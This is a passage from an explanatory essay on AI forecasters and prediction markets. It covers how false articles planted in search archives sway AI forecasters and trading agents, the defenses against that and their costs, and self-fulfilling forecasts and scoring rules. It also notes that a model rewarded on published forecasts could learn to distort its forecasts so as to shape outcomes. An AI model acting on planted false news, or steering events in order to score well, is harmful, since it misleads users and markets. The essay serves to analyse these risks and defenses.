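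| Article pointed the wrong way | 50% | 15% |

The articles pointed the right way about half the time, so the gains and losses canceled out. That average understates the harm to users, because someone else was now choosing their bets. Suppose a manipulator buys "yes" at 40 cents, and AI traders that believe a false story then push the price to 60. The manipulator can sell to them and make 20 cents per contract however the event turns out. Over many stories, the AI traders' forecasts might be right as often as before, but they would keep buying at bad prices.

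False articles worsen a forecaster's score when they point to the wrong outcome and improve it when they point to the right one, and these effects will not always cancel out. Only 15% of Lu and Zhang's questions resolved "yes", so false articles pointing toward "yes" raised their best forecaster's Brier score (lower is better) from 0.184 to 0.432, while false articles pointing toward "no" lowered it to 0.177. Anyone who watched only the score would have concluded that the articles pointing toward "no" had improved the forecaster.

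A manipulator may also care about just one question. If a false story raises a forecast from 10% to 90% for an event that does not happen, the forecaster's average Brier score over 500 questions worsens by only 0.0016, which would be hard to notice.

### From false forecasts to false prices

False news that changes an AI's forecast does not necessarily change the market price. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) found that false information changed an AI trading agent's decisions in 62% of tests, but it only estimated the possible effect on prices. *TradeTrap* (2025) fed false news to trading agents in replays of past markets, where the agents' trades could not affect prices.

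An earlier study, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), simulated a market for a thinly traded share. The agents, which followed decisions recorded from real language models, each held about 300 shares, and all of them saw the same false headline. The price rarely fell by 5% or more with 100 agents, but it did in about nine runs out of ten with 200 and in every run with 300 or more. With 400 agents, it fell by almost 10% on average. The price recovered within minutes as other traders bought the cheap shares, but the agents' owners had already sold at low prices.

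The fall was this steep partly because the agents all sold within four minutes. When each agent made decisions on its own timetable, 400 agents caused a fall of at least 5% in only 13% of runs. Dividing 200 agents among five investing styles also cut the rate of such falls from about 92% to 4%, but 400 agents with varied styles still crashed the market in every run.

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI traders can make prices more or less accurate, depending on what they read. In its simulations, the price followed the share's true value more closely with AI agents reading neutral commentary than with random traders. But when every agent read the same misleading commentary, the typical pricing error was five to seven times that of the random traders. This was a severe test, because the agents read the misleading claim in every round,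 were told to act on it, and saw no opposing view.

Neither simulation was of a prediction market, where people can research the question and hold a contract until it pays out. Forecasters can also check a news story against the market price. If they read that a minister has resigned but the contract on the resignation still sells for 5 cents, they have reason to doubt the story. This check fails if other AI traders have read the same story and already pushed the price up.

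### People believe false news too

Markets reacted to false news long before language models could trade. In 2000, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex cut its market value by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In 2013, hackers falsely reported explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and the US stock market lost an estimated $136 billion within three minutes. Automated trading contributed to that fall. In 2021, the cryptocurrency Litecoin rose about 30% after a fake press release announced a partnership with Walmart.

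These cases show that people can make the same kind of mistake, but not how often they do, because hoaxes that nobody believed are rarely recorded. None of the experiments gave the same false articles to human forecasters, so they do not show that AI forecasters are more gullible. Wang and Saxena argue that the difference is that human traders react in more varied ways. Some doubt a story, check it or miss it, and they can take the other side of the trade, whereas thousands of agents with similar models and the same news feed may all act on it at the same time.

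People also correct false stories. Walmart denied the Litecoin partnership, and anyone who had waited for the company to comment would have avoided the mistake. The experiments by Zhang and Stadie and by Lu and Zhang used frozen archives, where no company could issue a denial and no journalist could check the story, so the results best describe the first hours after publication. None of the experiments involved a real market.

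Longer-term forecasts were also harder to change. In the simple system, 72% of seven-day stock forecasts that disagreed with a false article switched after the model read it, compared with 54% of thirty-day forecasts. A government that takes weeks to prepare a decision has more time to see a correction than an agent that trades within minutes, but the correction helps only if the forecaster searches again and finds it.

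### Defenses and what they cost

One defense is to have a model read each article first and remove any that look false. In Zhang and Stadie's tests, 74% of opposing stock forecasts switched without this filter and 23% switched with it, which is close to the rate expected by chance. But the filter also removed 34% of the genuine passages and 47% of the genuine new articles used in the control. Real and invented events look alike to a model that has no information about the period, so a strict filter discards much of the news the forecaster needs.

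Another defense is to divide the archive among several runs of the model and take the median of their forecasts. Suppose eight runs each search a different eighth, and only one finds the false article. If that run answers 90% and the others answer 30%, the average rises to 37.5%, but the median stays at 30%. With this method, the share of opposing forecasts that switched fell from 82%, when all eight runs read the article, to 14%. But a genuine scoop may also reach only one run, and the system's response to real new articles fell by about a third.

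Using both methods together gave better protection, but a persistent attacker could still overcome it. Each forecast took 48 calls to a model instead of one, and the filter discarded 39% of the genuine news. Most AI forecasters that search the open web also cannot use the combination, because they do not control the search index and so cannot divide it up.

Restricting searches to known publishers seems simpler. Lu and Zhang found that limiting searches to the 2,000 most common publishers in their archive blocked false articles from unknown sites without making ordinary forecasts worse. But an archived article can carry a false publisher name, so the system needs proof of origin, such as a digital signature or a verified web domain. The restriction could also exclude the specialist newsletters and local-language reports that give some AI forecasters their advantage.

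A false report can pass a check of where it came from. The White House hoax would have passed because it came from the Associated Press's real account. So would a false takeover offer for Avon that appeared in the US securities regulator's official filing system in 2015, after which the company's shares rose 20%.

Dividing the work among several agents can reduce the effect of false news, depending on how they work together. In Wang and Saxena's October study, false news changed a single agent's decision in 75% of tests. When three analysts reported to a coordinator, whose summary went to a trader, the figure fell to 9%. When the analysts debated one another instead, it was 74%, because they persuaded each other to accept the false story. The comparison covered only eight stocks.

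Forecasters could also wait for a second source. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the false headline had no effect when agents ignored reports that no other source confirmed. The second source has to be independent, since news sites often copy each other. Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule that gives less weight to events with only one source, which would let Bridgewater's supervisor act on the doubts it already records. Nobody has measured how much genuine news such a rule would hold back. An official planning next year's budget can wait a day for confirmation, but if a trader waits, faster traders may move the price first.

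## Forecasts that change the events they describe

An honest and accurate forecaster can still do harm if enough people act on the forecast. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that fails because of a rumor that it is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their savings, but the bank has lent out most of the money and cannot get it back in a day, so it runs out of cash. Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. Forecasts can also be self-defeating. If an app warns that a road will be jammed, drivers take other routes and the road stays clear.

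In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that people's reactions to forecasts make accurate economic forecasting impossible. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarize his reasoning in *Performative Prediction*, any forecast with enough authority and reach changes what businesses and consumers do, and so changes the outcome. Forecasts can change outcomes this way, but the change does not always make them wrong.

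### Whether a correct forecast exists

When a forecaster publishes a probability p for an event, people react to it, and the event's true chance becomes f(p). The forecast is consistent if f(p) = p, meaning that p is still correct after people have reacted.

Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern: one by Herbert Simon on election polls, and *The Predictability of Social Events* by Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) on market prices. Both showed that a consistent forecast exists if f is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the published number never makes the true chance jump. For a single probability, f(p) − p is zero or positive when the forecaster publishes 0%, because the true chance cannot be lower, and zero or negative when the forecaster publishes 100%, because it cannot be higher. The difference must therefore equal zero for some p from 0 to 1, where f(p) = p. Both papers used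 a more general result, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which also covers forecasts of several quantities at once.

Even when a consistent forecast exists, the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know how people will react, including how many will believe the forecast. Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the event's probability f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p when everyone believes it. The consistent forecast is then 60%, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6. If only half of people believe it, f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p and the consistent forecast is 40%. An AI forecaster would have to raise its forecast from 40% to 60% as the share of people who believed it rose from half to all, even if nothing else changed. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found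 that a correct public forecast may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecast uses only a very narrow class of data.

If people react to a threshold, there may also be no forecast that stays accurate once it is published. Suppose a health ministry closes schools whenever the published chance of a serious epidemic is 50% or more. The true chance is 10% if schools close and 70% if they stay open. A forecaster who publishes 70% will be wrong because the schools close, and one who publishes 10% will be wrong because they don't.

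*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proved that forecasters can be calibrated even in such cases if they choose their forecasts partly at random. In this example, the forecaster could publish 49% two-thirds of the time and 50% the rest of the time. Epidemics would follow 70% of the 49% forecasts and 10% of the 50% forecasts, or 50% of all forecasts. Anyone who checked calibration by grouping similar forecasts would find almost no error.

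Perdomo's method learns from past cases and can be used without knowing f in advance. Its error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many cases. That is feasible for hospital patients but not for wars or epidemics. The forecasts may also be useless, since Perdomo showed that they can be perfectly calibrated and still explain none of the variation in outcomes. The epidemic forecasts come close to this. They are all about 50%, while the true chance is either 10% or 70%.

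### Two correct forecasts for one bank

Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate once published. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if the published chance is below 30%. At 30% or above, worried depositors withdraw their money and the true chance rises to 80%. If a forecaster publishes 5% for a hundred such banks, about five will fail, and if it publishes 80%, about eighty will. Both forecasts are well calibrated, so a forecaster cannot use calibration to choose between them.

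The Brier score favors whichever consistent forecast makes the outcome more predictable, even if that outcome is the bank's failure. A forecast is consistent if the probability of failure after publication matches the published number p. Its expected score is then p(1 − p), where lower is better. This is 0.0475 at 5% and 0.16 at 80%, so the forecaster does best by publishing 5% and keeping depositors calm. But if a panic raised the probability of failure to 98%, publishing 98% would score about 0.02, and the forecaster would do best by starting the panic.

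In Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues' *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023), the example is a newspaper whose AI forecasts a bank run. The chance of a run is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9),

which gives three consistent forecasts: 10%, 60% and 90%. The middle one is unstable. If the newspaper publishes 62%, the true chance is slightly above 62%, and if it publishes 58%, the true chance is slightly below 58%. An AI that kept revising its forecast to match the true chance would drift up to 90% in the first case and down to 10% in the second.

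Palacio-Vera explains why bank runs and traffic jams differ. He calls depositors "trackers" because they do what they expect others to do, and drivers choosing a road "hermits" because they do the opposite. In a group made up entirely of trackers, a forecast that everyone believes can come true even if the forecaster had no good reason for it, and it would then appear as a success in the forecaster's record.

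Prediction markets can behave the same way. If a contract on the bank's failure trades at 25 cents, the true chance of failure is 5%, so traders sell and the price falls to 5 cents. If someone pushes the price to 30 cents and depositors react, the true chance becomes 80%, so honest traders buy and the price rises to 80 cents. Informed traders, who corrected false prices in the earlier examples, would here push the price further in the manipulator's direction.

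### Why the best score can go to a false forecast

Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast does not affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that John McCarthy stated this assumption in a 1956 paper on scoring rules. Most later work makes the same assumption without stating it.

To see what happens without it, take a candidate who attracts more donors and volunteers when victory looks likely, so that f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The expected Brier score has two parts, one for the forecaster's inaccuracy and one for the uncertainty that remains:

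(f(p) − p)² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

| Published forecast | True chance | Inaccuracy | Remaining uncertainty | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 45% | 0.0225 | 0.2475 | 0.27 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The honest forecast is that the candidate has a 60% chance of winning, but a forecaster who cares only about the score will publish 100%. Publishing 100% raises the candidate's chance to 80%. The forecaster loses 0.04 because the forecast is less accurate but gains 0.08 because the result is more certain, so the score improves by 0.04.

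The distortion depends on how much influence the forecast has. Let a be the slope of f, so that each extra point in the forecast raises the true chance by a points. Setting the derivative of the expected score to zero gives

p − f(p) = a(p − 0.5).

If the best report falls between 0% and 100%, its error is therefore the forecast's influence multiplied by its distance from 50%. With the consistent forecast kept at 60%, the results are:

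| Influence (a) | Report with the best expected score | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% |
| 0.2 | 63.3% | 60.7% |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% |

At low influence the error is small, and a reader would hardly notice it. It grows much faster than the influence does.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the report with the best expected score almost never matches the true probabilities once it is published, whichever smooth proper scoring rule the forecaster faces. In their simulations with five possible outcomes and randomly chosen influence, the average distance between the reported and true probabilities was 0.10, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors. Forecasts strongly influenced the outcome in most of these simulations, so real errors would usually be smaller.

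Machine learning researchers call this problem "performative prediction", a term Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. In their framework, a forecast is performatively stable if no other forecast would have scored better on the events that followed the original. It is performatively optimal if no other forecast would score better when each is judged on the events that follow its own publication. In the election example, 60% is stable and 100% is optimal. A survey of the field, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), describes its aim as finding methods for producing models that work well in the conditions they create.

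Today's AI forecasters may have little incentive to distort their forecasts in this way, because developers can train them on events that have already happened, which no forecast can change. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this on a much larger scale. The incentive would appear if a developer rewarded a model for the accuracy of forecasts that the public had read. Training would then favor whatever habits had scored well, whether or not the model intended any manipulation.

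### How much published odds move voters

Election forecasts are the best-studied case. Before the 2016 US presidential election, forecasters gave Hillary Clinton a 70% to 99% chance of winning. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested whether such forecasts could keep people from voting.

In the first experiment, 4,151 people read a forecast for an invented Senate race, given either as a share of the vote or as the equivalent chance of winning. People who read that their candidate would get 55% of the vote expected the candidate to get 56.5% on average. People who read the equivalent, an 87% chance of winning, expected 64.6% of the vote, which would be a landslide. Some had confused the chance of winning with the share of the vote.

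In a second experiment, 1,171 people played five rounds of an election game. Each player started with $15 and joined one of two teams. Voting cost $1 and made the player's team more likely to win. Each member gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. Players saw a projected vote share and a chance of winning before deciding whether to vote. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance of winning was 20 points away from 50%, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

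Nate Silver, founder of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, replied that the first experiment showed people to be underconfident. The paper partly supports this, since people who read that the chance of winning was 87% put it at only 70%. But the same people expected a landslide, and someone who expects a landslide may see little point in voting, whatever probability they would give.

Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar experiments with Lucy Shen, objected that neither team had found a significant effect on whether people said they would vote. Westwood's team answered that 93% of people in their first experiment said they would, which left little room for differences, and that saying so takes no effort. Urminsky also argued that the effect partly limits itself, because people misjudge a race most when one side is far ahead, which is also when the most voters would have to stay home to change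 the result.

The statistician Andrew Gelman reviewed both sets of experiments in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020). He concluded that their findings on how people misread probabilities are consistent, but he did not know whether this misreading could swing an election. In his example, one voter in ten follows forecasts, two-thirds of these followers are Democrats, and followers are 5% less likely to vote. This would lower the Democratic margin by about 0.17 percentage points. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points, so an effect this small would matter only in the closest races. Westwood's team likewise acknowledges, in *Response to FiveThirtyEight’s Podcast about our paper, “Projecting confidence”*, that their experiments cannot show whether forecasts decided the 2016 election.

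Evidence from real elections is mixed. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after exit polls from the mainland had come out. But exit polls nearly settle who has won, unlike a forecast that gives a candidate a 70% chance. In an experiment during the 2010 races for governor, reported in *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) showed voters polls that made the contest look close or one-sided. The polls changed voters' beliefs about the race, but Westwood and colleagues list the experiment among those that found no effect on turnout. These results suggest that ordinary forecasts have little or no effect on turnout.

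### Donors, traders and officials

In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) argues that donors, journalists and party officials respond to market prices far more than voters do. A donor may privately doubt a candidate but keep giving because other donors seem loyal. If the candidate's price falls where everyone can see it, each donor learns that others have doubts too, and they may all stop giving at once.

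After Joe Biden's debate with Donald Trump in June 2024, the price of a contract on Biden's withdrawal reportedly rose from about 19% to about 50% within a day. Nechepurenko does not claim that this rise caused the panic in the Democratic Party. Donors and officials could see the price, but they had also seen the debate, so the episode cannot show how much the price added to the panic.

Nechepurenko proposes an index for predicting which price moves will influence people. It gives high values to moves that last, involve many traders, and come from mostly one-sided trading. The debate raised the price of a Trump victory by 11 points, but only 2 points of that remained four hours later. The July assassination attempt on Trump raised it by about the same amount, and that rise lasted. The index therefore predicts that the second rise would influence people more. This is plausible but untested,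 because the paper does not measure what donors or journalists did. Part of the index rests on rough estimates, and one-sided trading can come from a manipulator as well as from real agreement among traders.

There is better evidence that forecasts can move other prices. On election night in 2018, FiveThirtyEight's live model misread partial vote counts and briefly gave Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House. Westwood and colleagues report that the odds on the betting site PredictIt then rose above 50%, and that US government bond yields rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. The model may not have caused all of these moves, because the same partial counts may have misled some traders directly. Outside politics, *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) cites research showing that price estimates on the property website Zillow directly affect home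 sale prices.

Survey results differ on how many voters see market odds. Navigator Research's *Navigator Update 4.20.26* (2026) found in March that few registered voters were hearing much about prediction markets. *How Prediction Markets Are Becoming an Information Source for US Voters* (Bashir, 2026) describes a poll from the same month for the investment firm Paradigm, which found that over a third of likely voters used them, including 19% who looked at the odds without betting. The two polls asked different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

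Before the November 2026 midterms, some election officials planned to teach the public that market odds are not polls or vote counts (Fortune, 2026). Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* describes a fear that the odds would lead supporters of a trailing candidate to stay home. By August, people had bet on 460 of the 470 congressional seats at stake, according to Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026). But 87% of the congressional markets on Polymarket had drawn less than $10,000, and in 69% of those with current orders, $100 could move the price by 5 cents or more. A local reporter or donor who relied on such a price could be reacting to one person's small bet.

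The Anti-Corruption Data Collective warns that these odds could affect news coverage, fundraising and votes, but does not measure any such effect. Smart and colleagues also leave the question to future research. The argument that market prices already change elections is therefore based mostly on plausible reasoning.

### When everyone gets the same number

The number of people who could soon act on the same AI forecast is a greater concern than the size of these past effects. For example, a bank might have enough cash to repay 40% of its depositors. Each depositor consults a forecaster and withdraws if it puts the chance of failure at 30% or more. The forecasts average 25% and are typically off by 10 points.

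If each depositor uses a different forecaster and the forecasters' errors are independent, about 31% of depositors see a forecast of 30% or more and withdraw, and the bank survives. If they all use the same AI forecaster, there is a 31% chance that every depositor withdraws and the bank fails. The forecasts are equally accurate in both cases.

AI agents could make this worse because, as with false news, they may all react at once. A company might instruct its AI agent to move cash out of any bank whose forecast chance of failure reaches 30%, and the agent would do so within seconds. If many companies used the same threshold, the true chance of failure would jump when the forecast reached it, as in the simple example of the bank with two correct forecasts. Lee, Yang and colleagues want to build forecasting into general AI agents, and they list self-fulfilling predictions among the main challenges.

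Because AI forecasts cost little to produce, they also cover events that nobody used to forecast in public. A large bank has analysts, regulators and journalists watching it, so one more forecast of its failure changes little. A small credit union may have none of these. If an AI forecaster is the only source estimating the credit union's chance of failure, members have nothing to compare the estimate with.

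A chatbot's answer may influence events less than a market price does in one respect, because it is private. A depositor who reads it doesn't automatically know that others have read it too, so it doesn't coordinate people in the way Nechepurenko describes. Privacy would offer less protection if people assumed everyone was asking the same chatbot.

*Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium* (Kakade and Foster) studies what happens when all the players in a repeated game act on the same calibrated public forecast. In the long run, their choices follow combinations of Nash equilibria, in which no player could do better by changing only their own choice. This is reassuring if the game's only equilibrium is a good one. But when depositors decide whether to withdraw their money from a bank, each does best by doing what the others do. Everyone staying and everyone withdrawing are therefore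 both equilibria, so the result does not rule out a bank run.

### Hiding a forecast or changing its form

One possible remedy is to keep forecasts secret when the public's reaction could be dangerous. This was easier when few people could produce a good forecast. If anyone can buy one for $8, a central bank gains little by withholding its own, and depositors who pay for a forecast can withdraw their money before those who don't.

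Another option, which Oesterheld and colleagues mention, is to build AI systems that predict what would happen if their predictions had no influence. A developer could do this by hiding a random 5% of forecasts and rewarding the AI only for those. The AI would then have no reason to distort its forecasts, since its score would depend only on events that its forecasts could not affect. In the epidemic example, it would report 70%, which is the chance if nobody receives a warning and the schools stay open. A health ministry needs that number to decide whether to act. But some of the hidden forecasts would be warnings that could have saved lives, so a government might agree to hide forecasts of minor events but not of epidemics.

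The published 70% would still look wrong afterward. Once the schools close, the true chance is 10%, so the warning's expected Brier score is 0.45, much worse than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. Scoring forecasts without accounting for how people responded will penalize the most useful warnings. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes the same tension in medicine, where doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it.

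Forecasters can avoid this by giving a separate forecast for each response. In the epidemic example, they could report a 10% chance if schools close and a 70% chance if they stay open. Both numbers stay correct whatever the ministry decides, which no single number could do. Conditional forecasts are harder to score, because only one of the two situations happens, and a forecaster could exaggerate the danger of the option the ministry rejects. This matters most when officials use such forecasts to choose between policies.

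The form of a forecast can also change its effect. Gelman and the political scientist Julia Azari recommended reporting Clinton's share of the vote, such as 52% plus or minus 2 points, instead of her chance of winning. If the 2 points are one standard error, this is equivalent to an 84% chance of winning the popular vote, but it makes the race sound much closer. Urminsky replied that vote shares mislead people in the other direction, by making them underestimate the leader's chance of winning. Publishing both may not solve the problem, since players in Westwood's election game saw both and still voted less when the odds were lopsided.

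### Rewards that ignore influence

Developers could also change what they reward. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, for yes-or-no questions, some scoring rules can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the true probability, provided there is a known limit on the forecast's influence. These rules must reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%, and an AI trained this way might forecast poorly where the rewards are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, found a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate yes-or-no events, in a model where users can also audit the forecaster.

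A more practical approach is to treat the true chance as fixed each time the model updates, so that the model is never rewarded for changing it. In the election example, suppose the first forecast is 30%, which makes the true chance 45%. The next forecast for a similar race is then 45%, which makes the true chance 52.5%. Each step halves the distance to the consistent forecast of 60%. Self-defeating forecasts may need slower updates. If f(p) = 1 − p for a traffic jam and the first forecast is 70%, later forecasts will keep alternating between 30% and 70%. A forecaster who used the average of past results would settle near 50%.

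Markets can produce a similar result without any special rule. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that if every trader is small, the price ends up close to a consistent forecast. Suppose a price of p makes the event's true chance f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. At 50 cents the true chance is 55%, so traders buy, and at 70 cents it is 65%, so they sell. The price settles at 60 cents, where the true chance is also 60%. No trader can gain by exaggerating, because none can move the price enough to change the event. This protection weakens if one company controls a large share of the AI traders and has them act together.

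These methods remove the reward for false forecasts, but they provide no way to choose between two forecasts that would each be accurate if published. For the bank, a model that starts with a forecast of 25% will settle at 5%, and one that starts at 35% will settle at 80%. A developer or regulator could require the lower forecast, which would be accurate and would save most of the banks. But some banks are close to failure, and depositors need to know which. If depositors learned that the forecaster always published the lower one, they would have less reason to believe it, and a reassuring forecast would no longer prevent a run.

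## Forecasting what a policy would do

A government considering a policy needs to know what will happen with and without it. Accurate forecasts of both outcomes can still make a helpful policy look harmful, because governments tend to adopt policies when there is a problem. For example, they pass stimulus bills in recessions and close schools in epidemics.

### A stimulus that seems to cost jobs

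Suppose next year's economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A legislature is more likely to pass a stimulus bill in a bad economy, and the bill lowers unemployment in either case.

| Economy | Chance that the bill passes | Unemployment with it | Unemployment without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 90% | 7% | 8% |
| Good | 10% | 3.5% | 4% |

An AI forecaster does not yet know which economy is coming. If the bill passes, the economy is probably bad, so an accurate forecast of unemployment is

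0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 3.5% = 6.65%.

If the bill fails, the economy is probably good, and an accurate forecast is

0.1 × 8% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.4%.

An official who compares these numbers would conclude that the stimulus raises unemployment by 2.25 points. With both economies weighted equally, it actually cuts average unemployment by 0.75 points, from 6% to 5.25%.

The conditional forecasts mix the effect of the bill with the reasons it passed. A more skilled forecaster with the same information would give the same misleading numbers, because those numbers are the right answers to the questions. More information would help, since a forecaster who knew that the economy was bad would say 7% with the bill and 8% without it.

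### Letting a market choose

Robin Hanson recalls in *My Best Idea* (2026) that in April 1996 he first proposed using markets to choose between decisions. He later applied the idea to government. *Futarchy* proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and that traders bet on which policies would raise it. Defining this measure is as hard as it is in cost-benefit analysis. Traders would bet on welfare with the policy in one market and without it in another, and the proposal would become law if market prices clearly indicated that it would raise welfare. The exchange would refund all bets on the option that the government did not take.

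*Futarchy's fundamental flaw* argues that prices in conditional markets reflect correlation rather than causation. It gives the example of two markets on Tesla's share price, one conditional on Elon Musk staying as chief executive and the other on his being fired. If traders think the board would fire Musk only after finding an outstanding replacement, the price in the "fired" market will be high even if firing him today would hurt the company.

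In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson discusses an experiment that tested this with coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. There is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. A day before the markets close, everyone learns which way coin B lands. At the close, the organizer flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per contract on that coin if it lands heads, and refunds bets on the other coin.

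If B always lands heads, its price rises to $1 and contracts on it pay out. If B always lands tails, its price falls sharply and traders get their money back. A contract on B is therefore worth almost $1 before the announcement, even though A is the better coin. Traders did bid B far above A, but prices were right by the time the markets closed.

In a variant, the bias lasts until the decision. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the markets close immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that everyone learns B's type. In half of all cases the markets close first, and B lands heads in 59% of those. In the other half, the organizer flips B only if it always lands heads. The organizer therefore flips B in 79.5% of all cases, and it lands heads in 59% of all cases, so its contract is worth 0.59 ÷ 0.795, or about 74 cents. A's contract is worth only 60 cents, so if the markets close before B's type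 is known, the organizer flips B, even though A is more likely to land heads.

Hanson accepts both results but calls the problem avoidable. It arises when someone makes the decision using information that arrived after prices formed. Governments could prevent this by letting the market make the decision or by letting officials with inside knowledge trade. If the timing of the decision is uncertain, they could open a market before each possible decision date and include "wait" as an option. In the stimulus example, prices would be useful if traders knew the state of the economy when the legislature voted.

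Hanson adds in *Decision Selection Bias* that the bias is rarely large enough to reverse the advice. In a 2013 paper, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, he also argues that people who trust statistical studies of which policies raise GDP should trust similar advice from markets. Such studies can suffer from the same bias, but researchers can at least adjust them for the state of the economy, whereas a market price does not show what traders assumed about the economy.

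Putting the market in charge may not be enough either. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* notes that the earlier objections relied on outside facts, such as a trick coin, so Hanson could answer them by letting the market decide. But the market's approval can also be informative. Suppose each trader knows a little about the economy, and the market approves an expensive national celebration only when traders as a group are confident about it. Bets on welfare if the celebration is held then count only when the economy looks good, so their price is higher than the celebration itself would justify.

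Hanson also suggests rejecting 5% of approved proposals at random. If market prices decide which proposals are approved, an approved proposal can fail only through this lottery, so the rejected ones give a fair estimate of what happens without the policy. The lottery helps much less if a legislature decides. In the stimulus example, it would raise the accurate forecast for "no stimulus" from 4.4% to only 4.55%, because most failed bills would still fail in good times. Traders would need a separate contract that counts only bills rejected by lottery. Its accurate price would be 7.6%, compared with 6.65% for the contract on passing the stimulus, which correctly shows that the stimulus helps. However, the lottery would reject a bill in only 2.5% of cases, and the exchange would refund the bets in all the others. A trader who could earn $1,050 by correcting an error in an ordinary market would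 therefore earn only about $26 on average by correcting it in this one.

### When a forecaster can profit from a bad decision

Refunds also give traders a reason to lie. In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who will hire whichever of two software developers, A or B, is more likely to finish a project on time. The market's estimate is 60% for A and 80% for B. An expert agrees about B but believes A's chance is 70%.

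Suppose the manager pays $10,000 times any improvement in the Brier score, and can score only the forecast for the developer who gets the job. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because they didn't improve the forecast for B. If the expert instead pushes B's price down to 65%, the manager hires A, and the expert expects to earn 10,000 × 0.1², or $100, for improving the forecast for A. The manager can't score the false forecast for B, and ends up with the developer who is less likely to finish on time.

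In 2010 the computer scientists Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring rule can make honest reporting the best strategy for every trader if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best. They also found a way to reward a single expert for honestly revealing the best option, so a ministry that consults one AI forecaster may be safer from this kind of lie than one that runs a market.

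Chen and colleagues fix this by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the payment for each forecast by that chance. If an option has a 5% chance, forecasts about it earn 20 times the normal payment 5% of the time. The expected payment is the same as if the manager were certain to choose that option, so a trader gains nothing by influencing the decision. In the example, the expert still expects $100 for honesty. Lying about B now costs 10,000 × 0.15², or $225, so an expert who lies expects to lose $125 overall.

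Chen and colleagues also proved that every option must have some chance of being chosen, because otherwise some traders will do better by lying. But small chances make large payments possible. In a market with b = 10,000, the sponsor's loss on one option is normally at most about $6,900. If that option has a 1% chance, the limit rises to $690,000, and it grows without bound as the chance approaches zero.

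The manager must also go through with the random choice and sometimes hire the developer who looks worse. Chen and colleagues call this "simply not credible behavior". Following through would be even harder for a government, which would have to cancel a vaccination program it believed in because of a lottery, and then defend that decision to the people who fell ill. If traders expected ministers to overrule the lottery, the traders would again have a reason to lie. Hanson's lottery is easier to accept because it only blocks changes, but it would still sometimes block a good policy.

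### Asking an AI for the effect

Alexander's much simpler solution, which needs no contract, is to ask an AI forecaster for the effect itself. In Astral Codex Ten's example of the problem, an AI might give Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez a 90% chance of winning the presidency if nominated and Gavin Newsom 50%, because it assumes that Democrats would nominate a socialist only in an economic crisis, when voters would blame the Republicans. Newsom could still be the stronger candidate in any given economy. After seeing a draft of the post, FutureSearch added explicitly causal forecasts to its product.

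In the stimulus example, an AI that understood the request would answer 5.25% with the bill and 6% without it. But nobody can score both answers directly, because the bill either passes or fails. An AI could have an excellent record on ordinary questions despite a mistaken theory of what a stimulus does.

Ordinary scoring would penalize the right answer. When the bill passes, unemployment averages 6.65%, so a forecast of 5.25% has an expected squared error 1.96 higher than a forecast of 6.65%. A developer who trained a model on the results of past bills, without information about the economy at the time, would teach it to give the misleading answer. An official can make part of the forecast checkable by asking for unemployment with and without the bill in each kind of economy. If the bill passes in a bad economy, the forecast of 7% with the bill can be scored fairly, but the forecast of 8%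 without it cannot.

### Tests on experiments

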